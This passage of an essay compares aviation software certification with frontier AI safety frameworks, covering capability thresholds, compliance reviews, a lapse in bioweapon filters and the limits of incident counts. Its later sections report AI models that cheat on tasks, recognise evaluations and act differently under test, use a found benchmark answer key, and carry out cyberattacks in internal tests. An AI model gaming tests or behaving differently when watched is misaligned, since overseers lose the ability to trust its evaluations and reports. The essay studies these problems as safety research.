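The Council's figure for disagreement between assessors needs a similar correction. The 76% who acknowledged inconsistency were 39 of the 52 people who had worked with more than one FAA certification office and felt able to rate their main one. Slightly more than half of the 39 said the guidance they received was fundamentally different. In answer to a separate question, 26 of the 77 people who could rate their main office said they had received inconsistent guidance from within that office.

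These are small numbers from the late 1990s, and they come from companies that had to pay for the extra work. They still show that different examiners could make different demands of the same software. One respondent feared that the least safe products would become the most competitive because they faced the least scrutiny. But the survey found no sign that companies were choosing lenient offices. Most people who dealt with several offices did so because of where their customers were.

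More recent evidence suggests that audits are not arbitrary. In *Safety certification of airborne software*, Dodd and Habli (2012) call audit outcomes unpredictable but propose a statistical method for predicting them from data collected during development. They tried it on 58 software releases from nine aerospace projects and concluded that it could help engineers judge whether software was ready for certification. If outcomes depended only on the auditor's temperament, data about the software would not help to predict them. But predicting whether auditors will approve software doesn't show whether they are right to approve it.

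### Stricter enforcement or different rules

Better enforcement would fix failures where the rules already required the right thing. An assessor could have compared the date of the MCAS hazard assessment with the date of the last major design change, and demanded an update without knowing whether MCAS was dangerous. Assessors could also ask for proof that safety engineers had seen each derived requirement, and inspect work in progress so that companies can't write the documents at the end. In the survey, 13 people with Level A experience said they performed MC/DC on neither the source code nor the compiled code, which a competent audit should discover.

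This kind of enforcement needs people who understand the system. JATR thought the FAA may have had too few specialists on the MAX because of a staff shortage, and some engineers in the office that oversaw Boeing had little experience of the aircraft's key technical features. Simply demanding more documents could make things worse. In the FAA survey, 55% of respondents had been told to update documents near the end of a project when the changes made no difference to safety or maintenance.

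Enforcement would not have corrected the requirement at Warsaw, the FAA's assumption about how quickly pilots react, or the rule that let Boeing analyse the changes to the MAX separately, because a strict assessor could have confirmed compliance in all three cases. Clearer rules are also needed where assessors disagree, because two assessors who read a requirement differently will disagree just as much if both become stricter.

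JATR recommended that manufacturers assess every change at the level of the whole aircraft, and that they design hazards out instead of relying on pilots to respond correctly. Prokop recommends testing with real hardware and abnormal inputs, since tests based only on the requirements can't reveal what the requirements left out. These proposals respond to known accidents, but neither JATR nor Prokop offers data on whether companies that already work this way have fewer failures.

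Some of the changes could be small. A standard could require designers of any interlock to analyse what happens if it stays locked when the crew need it, and to test that case in the worst conditions the aircraft may operate in. At Warsaw, those conditions would have included a crosswind and a wet runway.

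## What frontier AI safety frameworks promise and what is known of their effect

In aviation, an industry committee writes the software standard, manufacturers follow it, and a regulator decides whether to accept the result. A frontier AI developer writes its own safety framework, follows it, and mostly judges for itself whether it has complied.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, published in April, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2. In each, the company lists abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and tests whether its models have reached its capability thresholds.

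OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The Decoder reports that OpenAI counts a danger as relevant only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible. OpenAI puts less well understood dangers into a separate research category while it works out how to test for them. Before releasing a model, OpenAI's decision-makers consider one report on its capabilities and another on its safeguards.

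### Automated research under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's policy covers the risk that AI takes over AI research. Models might then improve so quickly that other dangers arrive before anyone has prepared for them. In 2026 this part of the policy went through almost every stage, from testing to outside review, so it shows fairly well how a framework operates.

The obvious test is to give a model research tasks, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's summary, notes that models now do so well on the company's best tests of this kind that the scores no longer reveal much. The remaining option is to estimate how fast AI as a whole is improving, which is harder.

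Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI is improving, or Anthropic expects it to improve, twice as fast as it would without much help from AI. In this second case, the pace must also be double the fastest sustained progress from before AI contributed much, automation must be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

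Doubling the pace of progress takes more than doubling the yearly gain, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, developers in a baseline year use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Fitting two such years into one would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

Anthropic has had trouble settling on a definition. Until February 2026, the policy also had a lower threshold, for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that its latest model had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published a rewritten policy, and the current version has no lower threshold. Anthropic clarified the remaining threshold in April and revised it again in July.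 Under the July wording, steady overall progress does not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

Four months after the last revision, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold anyway, although the changes could look like an attempt to avoid crossing it.

Zinner (2026) traces how that happened in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that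 the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, it disclosed that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner points out that both can be true, because the assessment covers a single model and the filing covers where the company expects its research to go. But the filing doesn't identify those future models or give the size of the expected acceleration, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

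Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop work. The policy lists the company's plans for this stage, which include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, and systematic tests of how its models tend to behave. It also requires outside review of any risk report on such capable models that leaves out important information. If the models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, the announcement came almost four months late. The delay may have made little difference this time, since METR reviewed the relevant part of the August report anyway.

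On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, which appears to be *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

It is hard to tell how much the framework contributed to the pause. The policy requires Anthropic to delay development or release in only two cases. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead in models this capable and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every rival with such models can make that argument and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Otherwise, a pause is voluntary. The executives who decided to pause also run the company that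 wrote the policy, so they might have paused without it, just as careful companies might build safe software without a standard.

OpenAI has also acted on a threshold. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. Critical is the top threshold in OpenAI's framework, and a model that reaches it needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI announced the result quickly and before it was certain, which suggests that the threshold affected what the company did. How much this reduced risk depends on the safeguards that followed.

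### Steps, results and recommendations

A commitment can promise that the company will take a step or that it will achieve a result. Anthropic's policy contains both:

| Commitment | Kind | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk report every three to six months | Step | Compare the publication dates |
| Show the full report to at least 200 employees | Step | Ask for the company's records |
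| Commission a review of procedural compliance about once a year | Step | Ask for the review |
| Keep the filters against weapons requests at least as robust as the first version | Result | Attack both versions and compare |
| Find more ways around its safeguards than paid outside testers do | Result | Compare the two sets of findings |
| When clearly in the lead, delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Result, under a condition | Judge the argument and the state of Anthropic's rivals |

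Most of the firm commitments are to take particular steps. Among the commitments to achieve a result, Anthropic's promise to outperform outside testers is unusually clear. Anthropic pays members of the public who find "jailbreaks", which are ways to make a model ignore its safeguards, and it aimed to find more jailbreaks with its own methods than all these people combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It compared an automated system with the public's attempts on its biological weapons filters between April and September. However, Anthropic assessed its own performance, and a company that finds more jailbreaks than the public can still miss one that a determined attacker finds.

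The most demanding outcomes that Anthropic's policy describes are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them unilaterally. For example, a developer whose AI can automate research should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) were stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Semafor reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026, partly because one executive thought unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace, and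 the world could end up less safe.

That may be right about the total risk from AI. It also means that Anthropic could fully follow its policy while the risk from its models is high, as long as it admits this and explains its reasoning. IEC 61508 at least sets a target failure rate, though hardly anyone checks whether software meets it.

OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. According to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), the company may change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the goal is for safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, so the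 framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They usually inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, only afterwards. Both bodies must approve the report if the decision depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

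The same two executives propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, whereas aviation used DO-178B for 19 years. Anyone measuring the effect of Anthropic's policy will have only a few weeks or months of data for most versions.

The company can also depart from its stated practices without changing the policy. If its safeguards stop matching the description in a risk report, it may make them match again or report the deviation later, though it should try to avoid lasting changes that significantly raise the risk.

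### Laws that rely on frameworks

Regulators have started to rely on frontier AI safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two laws that use them, one of which is the EU AI Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice. Those that sign must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria for managing risk. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

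California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation is legally unclear. GovAI lists New York's RAISE Act as another law that builds on frameworks.

Fining companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. For example, a company that says only that it "may consider" pausing hasn't broken a promise if it doesn't pause. The European code partly avoids this problem by setting criteria that a framework has to meet.

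The laws may also influence the best-known frameworks less than expected. Where legal requirements differ from its policy, Anthropic addresses them in separate documents, and it published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. OpenAI (2026) introduced a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices match the Californian and European rules. OpenAI says that this document builds on its Preparedness Framework, and that the Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. A company might therefore be able to weaken such extra practices without breaking the law.

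### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit organisation SaferAI, also made the most detailed assessment of what frameworks contain. They graded twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject, 25% if it covered the subject partially and with few details, and 100% if its treatment was exemplary. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise. One researcher graded each criterion, and two others checked the grades for consistency.

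| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8%. A company could reach 54% by copying the best existing version of each provision (last row), so a lack of known alternatives doesn't explain most of the low scores. The scores for Anthropic and Google DeepMind may be out of date, because both companies have since revised their frameworks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds the April revision better overall, with stronger security requirements, but calls the new governance section thin.

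All twelve frameworks scored 10% or less on finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. This is a serious gap if AI resembles other software, where many accidents began with a situation engineers had not foreseen. All twelve also scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will tolerate. Without that figure, an outsider can't judge whether a threshold is too high. The reactor's owner likewise needed to decide how often a burst was acceptable before choosing a safety integrity level.

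These grades assess only the written frameworks. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well for defining a threshold clearly but set it too high to catch a dangerous model. A company could also ignore what it wrote. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the usual document on its evaluations, although it had committed to share the results. Another company might take precautions that it never mentions.

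Other organisations grade differently. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also looks at what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that bringing typical frameworks up to the best existing practice could make AI substantially safer, but only "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". Nobody has tested that assumption, a complaint Fenton and Neil also made about software standards in 1998.

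### Reviews of Anthropic's compliance

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls. It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced some placeholder test tasks without updating the policy, although one reading of the rules required an update. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The policy also required tests designed to show that a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from danger, and the tests in one area were not designed to do this.

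Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed better tracking of compliance and more flexible rules. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. Both changes may have been sensible, since Anthropic found that the short interval had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, and that nobody could yet estimate such a margin with confidence. But if a company relaxes the rules it has broken, its compliance record will improve even if its models are no safer.

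The current policy also calls for a third party to check, about once a year, whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. This review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that a risk report came out on time and went to 200 employees, but would not have to consider whether the report was right.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the risk may still have been very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report afterwards, so outside review may at least improve the reasoning that a company publishes.

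The quality of such a review depends on its terms. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had extensive access to private data, but Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up their work. METR could still publish its main conclusions about the risk, and it disclosed what kinds of evidence were missing.

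Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had much less access, working only from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself. They reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The report sets out this argument as eight numbered claims, rather like a safety case, which gives reviewers something specific to dispute. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, but it did not use the veto or remove anything. The terms should be better when Anthropic's policy requires a review, because reviewers may then publish anything except confidential information.

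### Eleven months without bioweapon filters

The clearest known failure to apply a safeguard came to light in August 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's filters against biological weapons requests did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and exchanged around 133 million messages and replies with the models.

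A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so nobody was reviewing what the contractors asked. Anthropic later used one of its models to search every message they had sent, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own staff, 378 came from people deliberately testing the safeguards, and 62 came from neither group.

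The framework covered this situation. Since 2024, it had allowed Anthropic to use different safeguards for internal work and for sufficiently trusted users, as long as Anthropic controlled who had access and monitored what they did. But outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that would have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Logging was also off, so it is hard to see how Anthropic met either condition.

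Stelling and colleagues published their scores during these eleven months, and gave Anthropic the highest mark of the twelve companies for its commitments on reducing risks. They graded the text correctly by their own criteria. In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic also assessed this risk more favourably than it now thinks was justified. Neither the study nor the report revealed the gap. Technicians find a stuck valve by trying to close it, and a tester might similarly have found this gap in minutes by typing a forbidden request into the contractors' platform.

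The framework may still have helped once Anthropic knew about the problem, because the public might otherwise never have heard of it. The current policy requires risk reports to cover noteworthy cases in which safeguards differed from their earlier description, and Anthropic disclosed the failure in its next report.

Anthropic disclosed in June that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic cited recent incidents of this kind when it raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low".

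For models that misbehave, the policy mainly commits Anthropic to describe their abilities and tendencies, how it monitors them, and how large it thinks the risk is. Anthropic expects to be able to argue convincingly that its models won't carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely, but it doesn't guarantee this. The attacks may therefore not have broken any commitment, much as the A320's software at Warsaw didn't break any requirement.

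### Counting incidents

These cases show that a company with a detailed framework can leave a safeguard off for months, and that its models can do harmful things without an obvious breach of the framework. They can't show whether frameworks reduce such incidents, because nobody knows how many would have happened without the frameworks.

A simple count could even point the wrong way. A framework that requires more logging and reporting will bring more incidents to light. Suppose two developers are the same size:

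| | Developer with a framework | Developer without one |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happen | 20 | 30 |
| Share that the developer notices and publishes | 60% | 10% |
| Published incidents | 12 | 3 |

Even if the framework has prevented a third of the incidents, the developer that follows it seems to have four times as many as one that doesn't. Incident counts also depend on how much the models are used. If a company's models do ten times as much work as a year earlier and incidents double, the number of incidents per unit of work has fallen by 80%.

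It would be hard to isolate the effect of frameworks by comparing companies that have them with companies that don't. Stelling and colleagues list six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that promised in 2024 to publish a framework but had not done so, and two, Alibaba and DeepSeek, that never promised one. These companies build different models for different customers and may disclose less. They may also have been less cautious to begin with, which would create the same selection effect as in a comparison of certified and uncertified factories.

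The frameworks mainly aim to prevent catastrophes, and the absence of one so far provides very little information about whether they work. If twelve companies had each followed a framework for two years without a catastrophe, for a total of 24 company-years, the method applied earlier to railway signalling would give 95% confidence only that the rate was below one catastrophe per company every eight years (3 ÷ 24 = 0.125 a year). Across all twelve companies, that limit equals three catastrophes every two years.

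## Whether to rely on AI frameworks that have not been validated

The record of older standards suggests an argument against relying on frontier AI safety frameworks:

1. Nobody has shown that complying with process standards for safety-critical software reduces failures.
2. AI frameworks resemble those standards.
3. So complying with a framework should not yet count as evidence that a model is safe.

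The evidence on older standards supports the starting point, as long as a lack of proof that frameworks work isn't treated as proof that they don't. But the conclusion is too strong. Compliance is evidence of safety if complying developers are more likely to produce safe models, even if the frameworks aren't the reason. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and that 90% of safe models but only 60% of dangerous ones come from developers who followed their frameworks. Learning that a developer complied then lowers the chance that its model is dangerous from 10% to about 7%. This is weak evidence, and nobody knows the real percentages. A more defensible conclusion is that compliance shouldn't yet settle any decision that would go badly wrong if the framework had no effect.

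This weaker conclusion hardly depends on whether AI frameworks resemble DO-178C. If they had nothing in common, the lack of proof that DO-178C works would have little bearing on AI frameworks, but there would still be no proof that AI frameworks work. The resemblance matters more to people who want AI frameworks to share aviation's reputation for safety.

### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

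Aviation and railway standards drew on long experience and past accidents, whereas the first AI frameworks date from 2023. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) observed that these early frameworks generally did not build on, or even cite, the existing risk management literature.

An AI model also has no full specification. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) gives the example of automatic braking. With ordinary software, a designer decides in advance how the car will respond to its radar and speed readings, and testers can check the code against those decisions. With a neural network, nobody has made those decisions explicitly, and the car's responses emerge on the road, after testing and certification.

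This removes what DO-178C seems to do best, which is making code match its requirements. Some AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, but engineers can't trace a sentence in such a document to the part of the model that carries it out. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that computer scientists cannot yet provide robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. But frameworks address a narrower question than whether a model is correct in every respect. For example, a tester can try to get weapons instructions out of a model without a specification of everything else it does.

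Operating experience also goes out of date quickly. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two successive Anthropic models a task on which they tended to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line barely changed how often Fable 5.1 cheated (from 57% to 53%), but it cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result is right, a tester who had learned from Fable 5.1 that such hints hardly matter would have been wrong about Fable 5.2.

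Even a small change to a model can make it less reliable. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers retrained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Experience with a safeguard outside the model, such as a filter or data centre security, should carry over better to a new model, unless that model is much better at getting around the safeguard.

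Finally, AI developers largely write and judge their own rules. In aviation, as Campos and colleagues point out, the regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures, whereas an AI developer sets it implicitly by choosing safeguards and accepting the remaining risk. Bengio and colleagues know of no established way to validate that choice before release. Outside testing can be optional. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Mythos 5.1 was the first model Anthropic had released without going through the institute. Boeing's employees also approved much of their own work on the 737 MAX, but the FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft.

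### Models that recognise tests

A reactor controller closes its valve at a given temperature reading whether the heat is real or simulated, so its owner can use a simulation to learn how it will behave in an emergency. An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so its test results may not show how it will behave in real use.

For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions and asked twelve models which came from tests and which from real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best would 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each company's family of closed models.

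Those models answered a direct question, but some also raise the subject without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

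A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the answer. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

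Researchers have found that suspecting a test can make a model act more safely or less safely. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks for robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and in 39% of its other runs, but the study found that such suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one run, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, then decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

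Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work that also found that the effect of test awareness varied in size and direction, in that case from model to model.

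A developer therefore can't assume that test scores overstate its model's safety, or correct the scores by a standard amount. More testing of the same kind won't help either. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proves this with two imaginary models. One always behaves well when a situation looks like a test and never behaves well when it doesn't. The other behaves well half the time in every situation. If half the runs look like tests, both models average 50%, however many runs there are. Telling them apart requires comparing the runs that look like tests with those that don't.

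A difference between how often a model misbehaves in tests and in real use can reverse a decision about safety. In Vishwarupe and colleagues' example, a developer will accept covert misbehaviour in up to 10% of cases and observes it in 5% of tests. If the test conditions lower the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%.

A model that writes a working cyberattack during a test has shown that it can write one, whether or not it recognised the test. A claim that a model can't do something, or rarely does it, is much less reliable. The tests in a framework are therefore usually better grounds for adding a safeguard than for leaving one out. Even a success needs checking. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a web research benchmark, found the answer key and used it.

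### What AI developers can count

Other differences favour AI frameworks, because developers can count things that aircraft makers can't. Suppose a developer reviews 100 million conversations and finds none in which its model gave usable instructions for a weapon. The developer can then be 95% confident that the rate is below three in 100 million, by the formula applied earlier to hours without a failure. If its reviewers would notice only one such conversation in ten, the limit rises to three in ten million. The share they notice may be falling, if AISI is right about monitoring. The developer also must assume that future users will resemble past ones, and for some weapons a single conversation could be enough to cause serious harm.

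Minor incidents are common enough to study, as workplace injuries are, and developers can repeat a test thousands of times with and without a safeguard. Lohn points out that testing every human operator of a critical system in depth would be impractical. Copies of an AI model are identical, so testing one in depth provides evidence about all of them. But they also share any flaw, whereas human operators differ enough that they are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

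Records of real use also let developers check the tests. Hsu and Arnesen needed such records to find the gap, and OpenAI has started to track it. All this makes it easier to find out whether frameworks work, at least for common harms, but nobody has done so yet.

### Relying now, giving no credit, or relying in stages

One argument for relying on frameworks now is that waiting for proof leaves nothing in place. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may be ineffective or even harmful, but delay may leave society vulnerable. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Aviation regulators relied on DO-178B without the proof its critics wanted, and the safety record was excellent. AI frameworks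 have also prompted some precautions already, as in 2025, when several developers strengthened their safeguards because they couldn't rule out that a new model had crossed a capability threshold.

These are good reasons to have frameworks and to make companies follow them, but not to treat a model as safe because its developer followed one. People who trust a framework too much may neglect other precautions, as people did with the Nimrod because they assumed it was "safe anyway". Campos and colleagues warn that if a developer never defines how much risk it will tolerate, the risk can keep rising as models improve and safeguards become less adequate. The developer could comply with its framework the whole time. Casper and his co-authors themselves want early regulation to focus on producing evidence, which doesn't require anyone to trust the frameworks yet.

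At the other extreme, regulators and customers could give compliance no credit until someone shows that it has an effect. The Windows evaluations support this view, because two products with very different rates of critical vulnerabilities met the same requirements. Giving credit also encourages companies to write rules they can easily meet. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. Without that credit, a developer that wants people to trust its model has to show them evidence about the model.

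But credit also gives developers a reason to comply, and certification seems most likely to improve safety when a company loses something by failing. Bengio and colleagues note that developers who invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those who put speed first. A developer that gains nothing from its framework might abandon it and stop producing the logs and reports that researchers need to test whether frameworks work. Legal liability for harm could replace part of the incentive, but harm from AI can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, and compensation would come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

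A third approach is to require compliance now but rely more on the frameworks only as evidence for them accumulates. Lohn lists limited approval followed by real-world observation among the usual ways to gain assurance. Self-driving cars began in small numbers and confined areas, and the American military puts conventional weapons into limited operation before deploying them fully. Rushby and his colleagues proposed a similar staged method for flight software. The public gets whatever protection the frameworks provide in the meantime, and developers benefit from collecting evidence.

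Limited approval works badly when the first failure could be a catastrophe, which is why Lohn considers it less useful for nuclear power plants. Frequent releases also make it difficult, because a new model may arrive before there is much experience with the old one.

Regulators could reduce that second difficulty by tracking the framework's record instead of each model's, so that every release would be another trial. Suppose a developer uses its framework to predict, before each release, that nobody will get past its safeguards in some specified way within two months, and the prediction comes true ten times in a row. The formula for past successes then gives an 11/12 chance that the next prediction will also come true. With a release every two months, ten trials would take less than two years. But the models would have to be fairly similar, and the framework would have to change less often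 than Anthropic's did in 2026. Someone other than the developer would also have to decide when the record was good enough to justify more reliance.

Relying on frameworks in stages still seems the best of these approaches, because it protects people in the meantime and rewards developers for finding out whether their frameworks work. How much evidence each stage should require depends on how people want to use the framework.

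### Four uses of a framework

| Use | Cost if the framework doesn't work | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a developer | Effort that could have gone into better precautions | Plausible reasons, and tests showing that each safeguard does something |
| Informing the public | A false picture of the risk | Outside checks that the developer's reports are accurate and complete |
| Earning a legal presumption of safety | Victims have to prove a danger that the law assumed away | A reduction in harm that compliance itself caused |
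| Justifying release of a dangerous model | Possibly a catastrophe | Direct evidence about this model and its safeguards in real conditions |

A developer can sensibly follow an unproven framework, just as engineers review code without knowing how many accidents the reviews prevent. A framework can also inform the public even if it prevents no harm, provided the developer's reports are true. Anthropic's February risk report did not fully meet that condition, because it underestimated the danger from contractors' unfiltered access.

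Under a legal presumption of safety, a court or regulator would treat a complying developer's model as safe unless someone proved otherwise. The people who had to prove the model unsafe would usually know much less about it than its developer.

The presumption would lead less careful developers to comply too, so it can't rest on careful developers being the ones who comply now. In the earlier example of 200 factories, the certified ones had fewer injuries only because careful managers were more likely to apply. If the law rewarded the certificate and all 200 factories got one, the certified average would rise from 2.8 injuries to 4, the same as for the whole region, and a court could learn nothing from the certificate. Any remaining safety benefit would have to come from compliance itself. The European code of practice is more limited than such a presumption, because it concerns a developer's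 legal duties and not whether its model is safe.

Even proof that a framework reduces risk would not justify releasing a dangerous model, because the framework could halve the risk and still leave it far too high. Campos and colleagues suggest that a developer could set a limit such as a 10% chance per year that its model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. To show from experience, with 95% confidence, that the risk is within that limit, the developer would need nearly 30 years without such an attack. It therefore has to estimate the parts of the risk separately and combine them.

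Suppose 20 groups a year try to use the model for an attack, the safeguards stop 99% of them, and a quarter of those who get through succeed. The developer should then expect 0.05 successful attacks a year, which is within the limit. If a wrong setting switches the safeguards off, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platform, the expected number rises to five a year. The decision to release the model therefore depends heavily on whether the safeguards stop 99% of attempts and whether they stay on. A developer could publish every report on time without knowing either.

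## How a frontier AI safety framework could be tested

Graydon and Holloway describe four strategies for finding out whether a standard works. Researchers could use all of them on a frontier AI safety framework:

| Strategy | Possible study | Data needed, and who holds them | Result that would count against the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the parts | Plant dangerous abilities or aims in some models, then run the framework's tests on them | Models and test procedures, held mostly by developers | Evaluators miss many planted faults, or flag harmless models about as often |
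| Test necessary conditions | Ask several assessors to judge the same evidence separately; score forecasts made before release | Full risk reports and evidence, held by developers and a few reviewers | Assessors disagree, or events the developer called unlikely keep happening |
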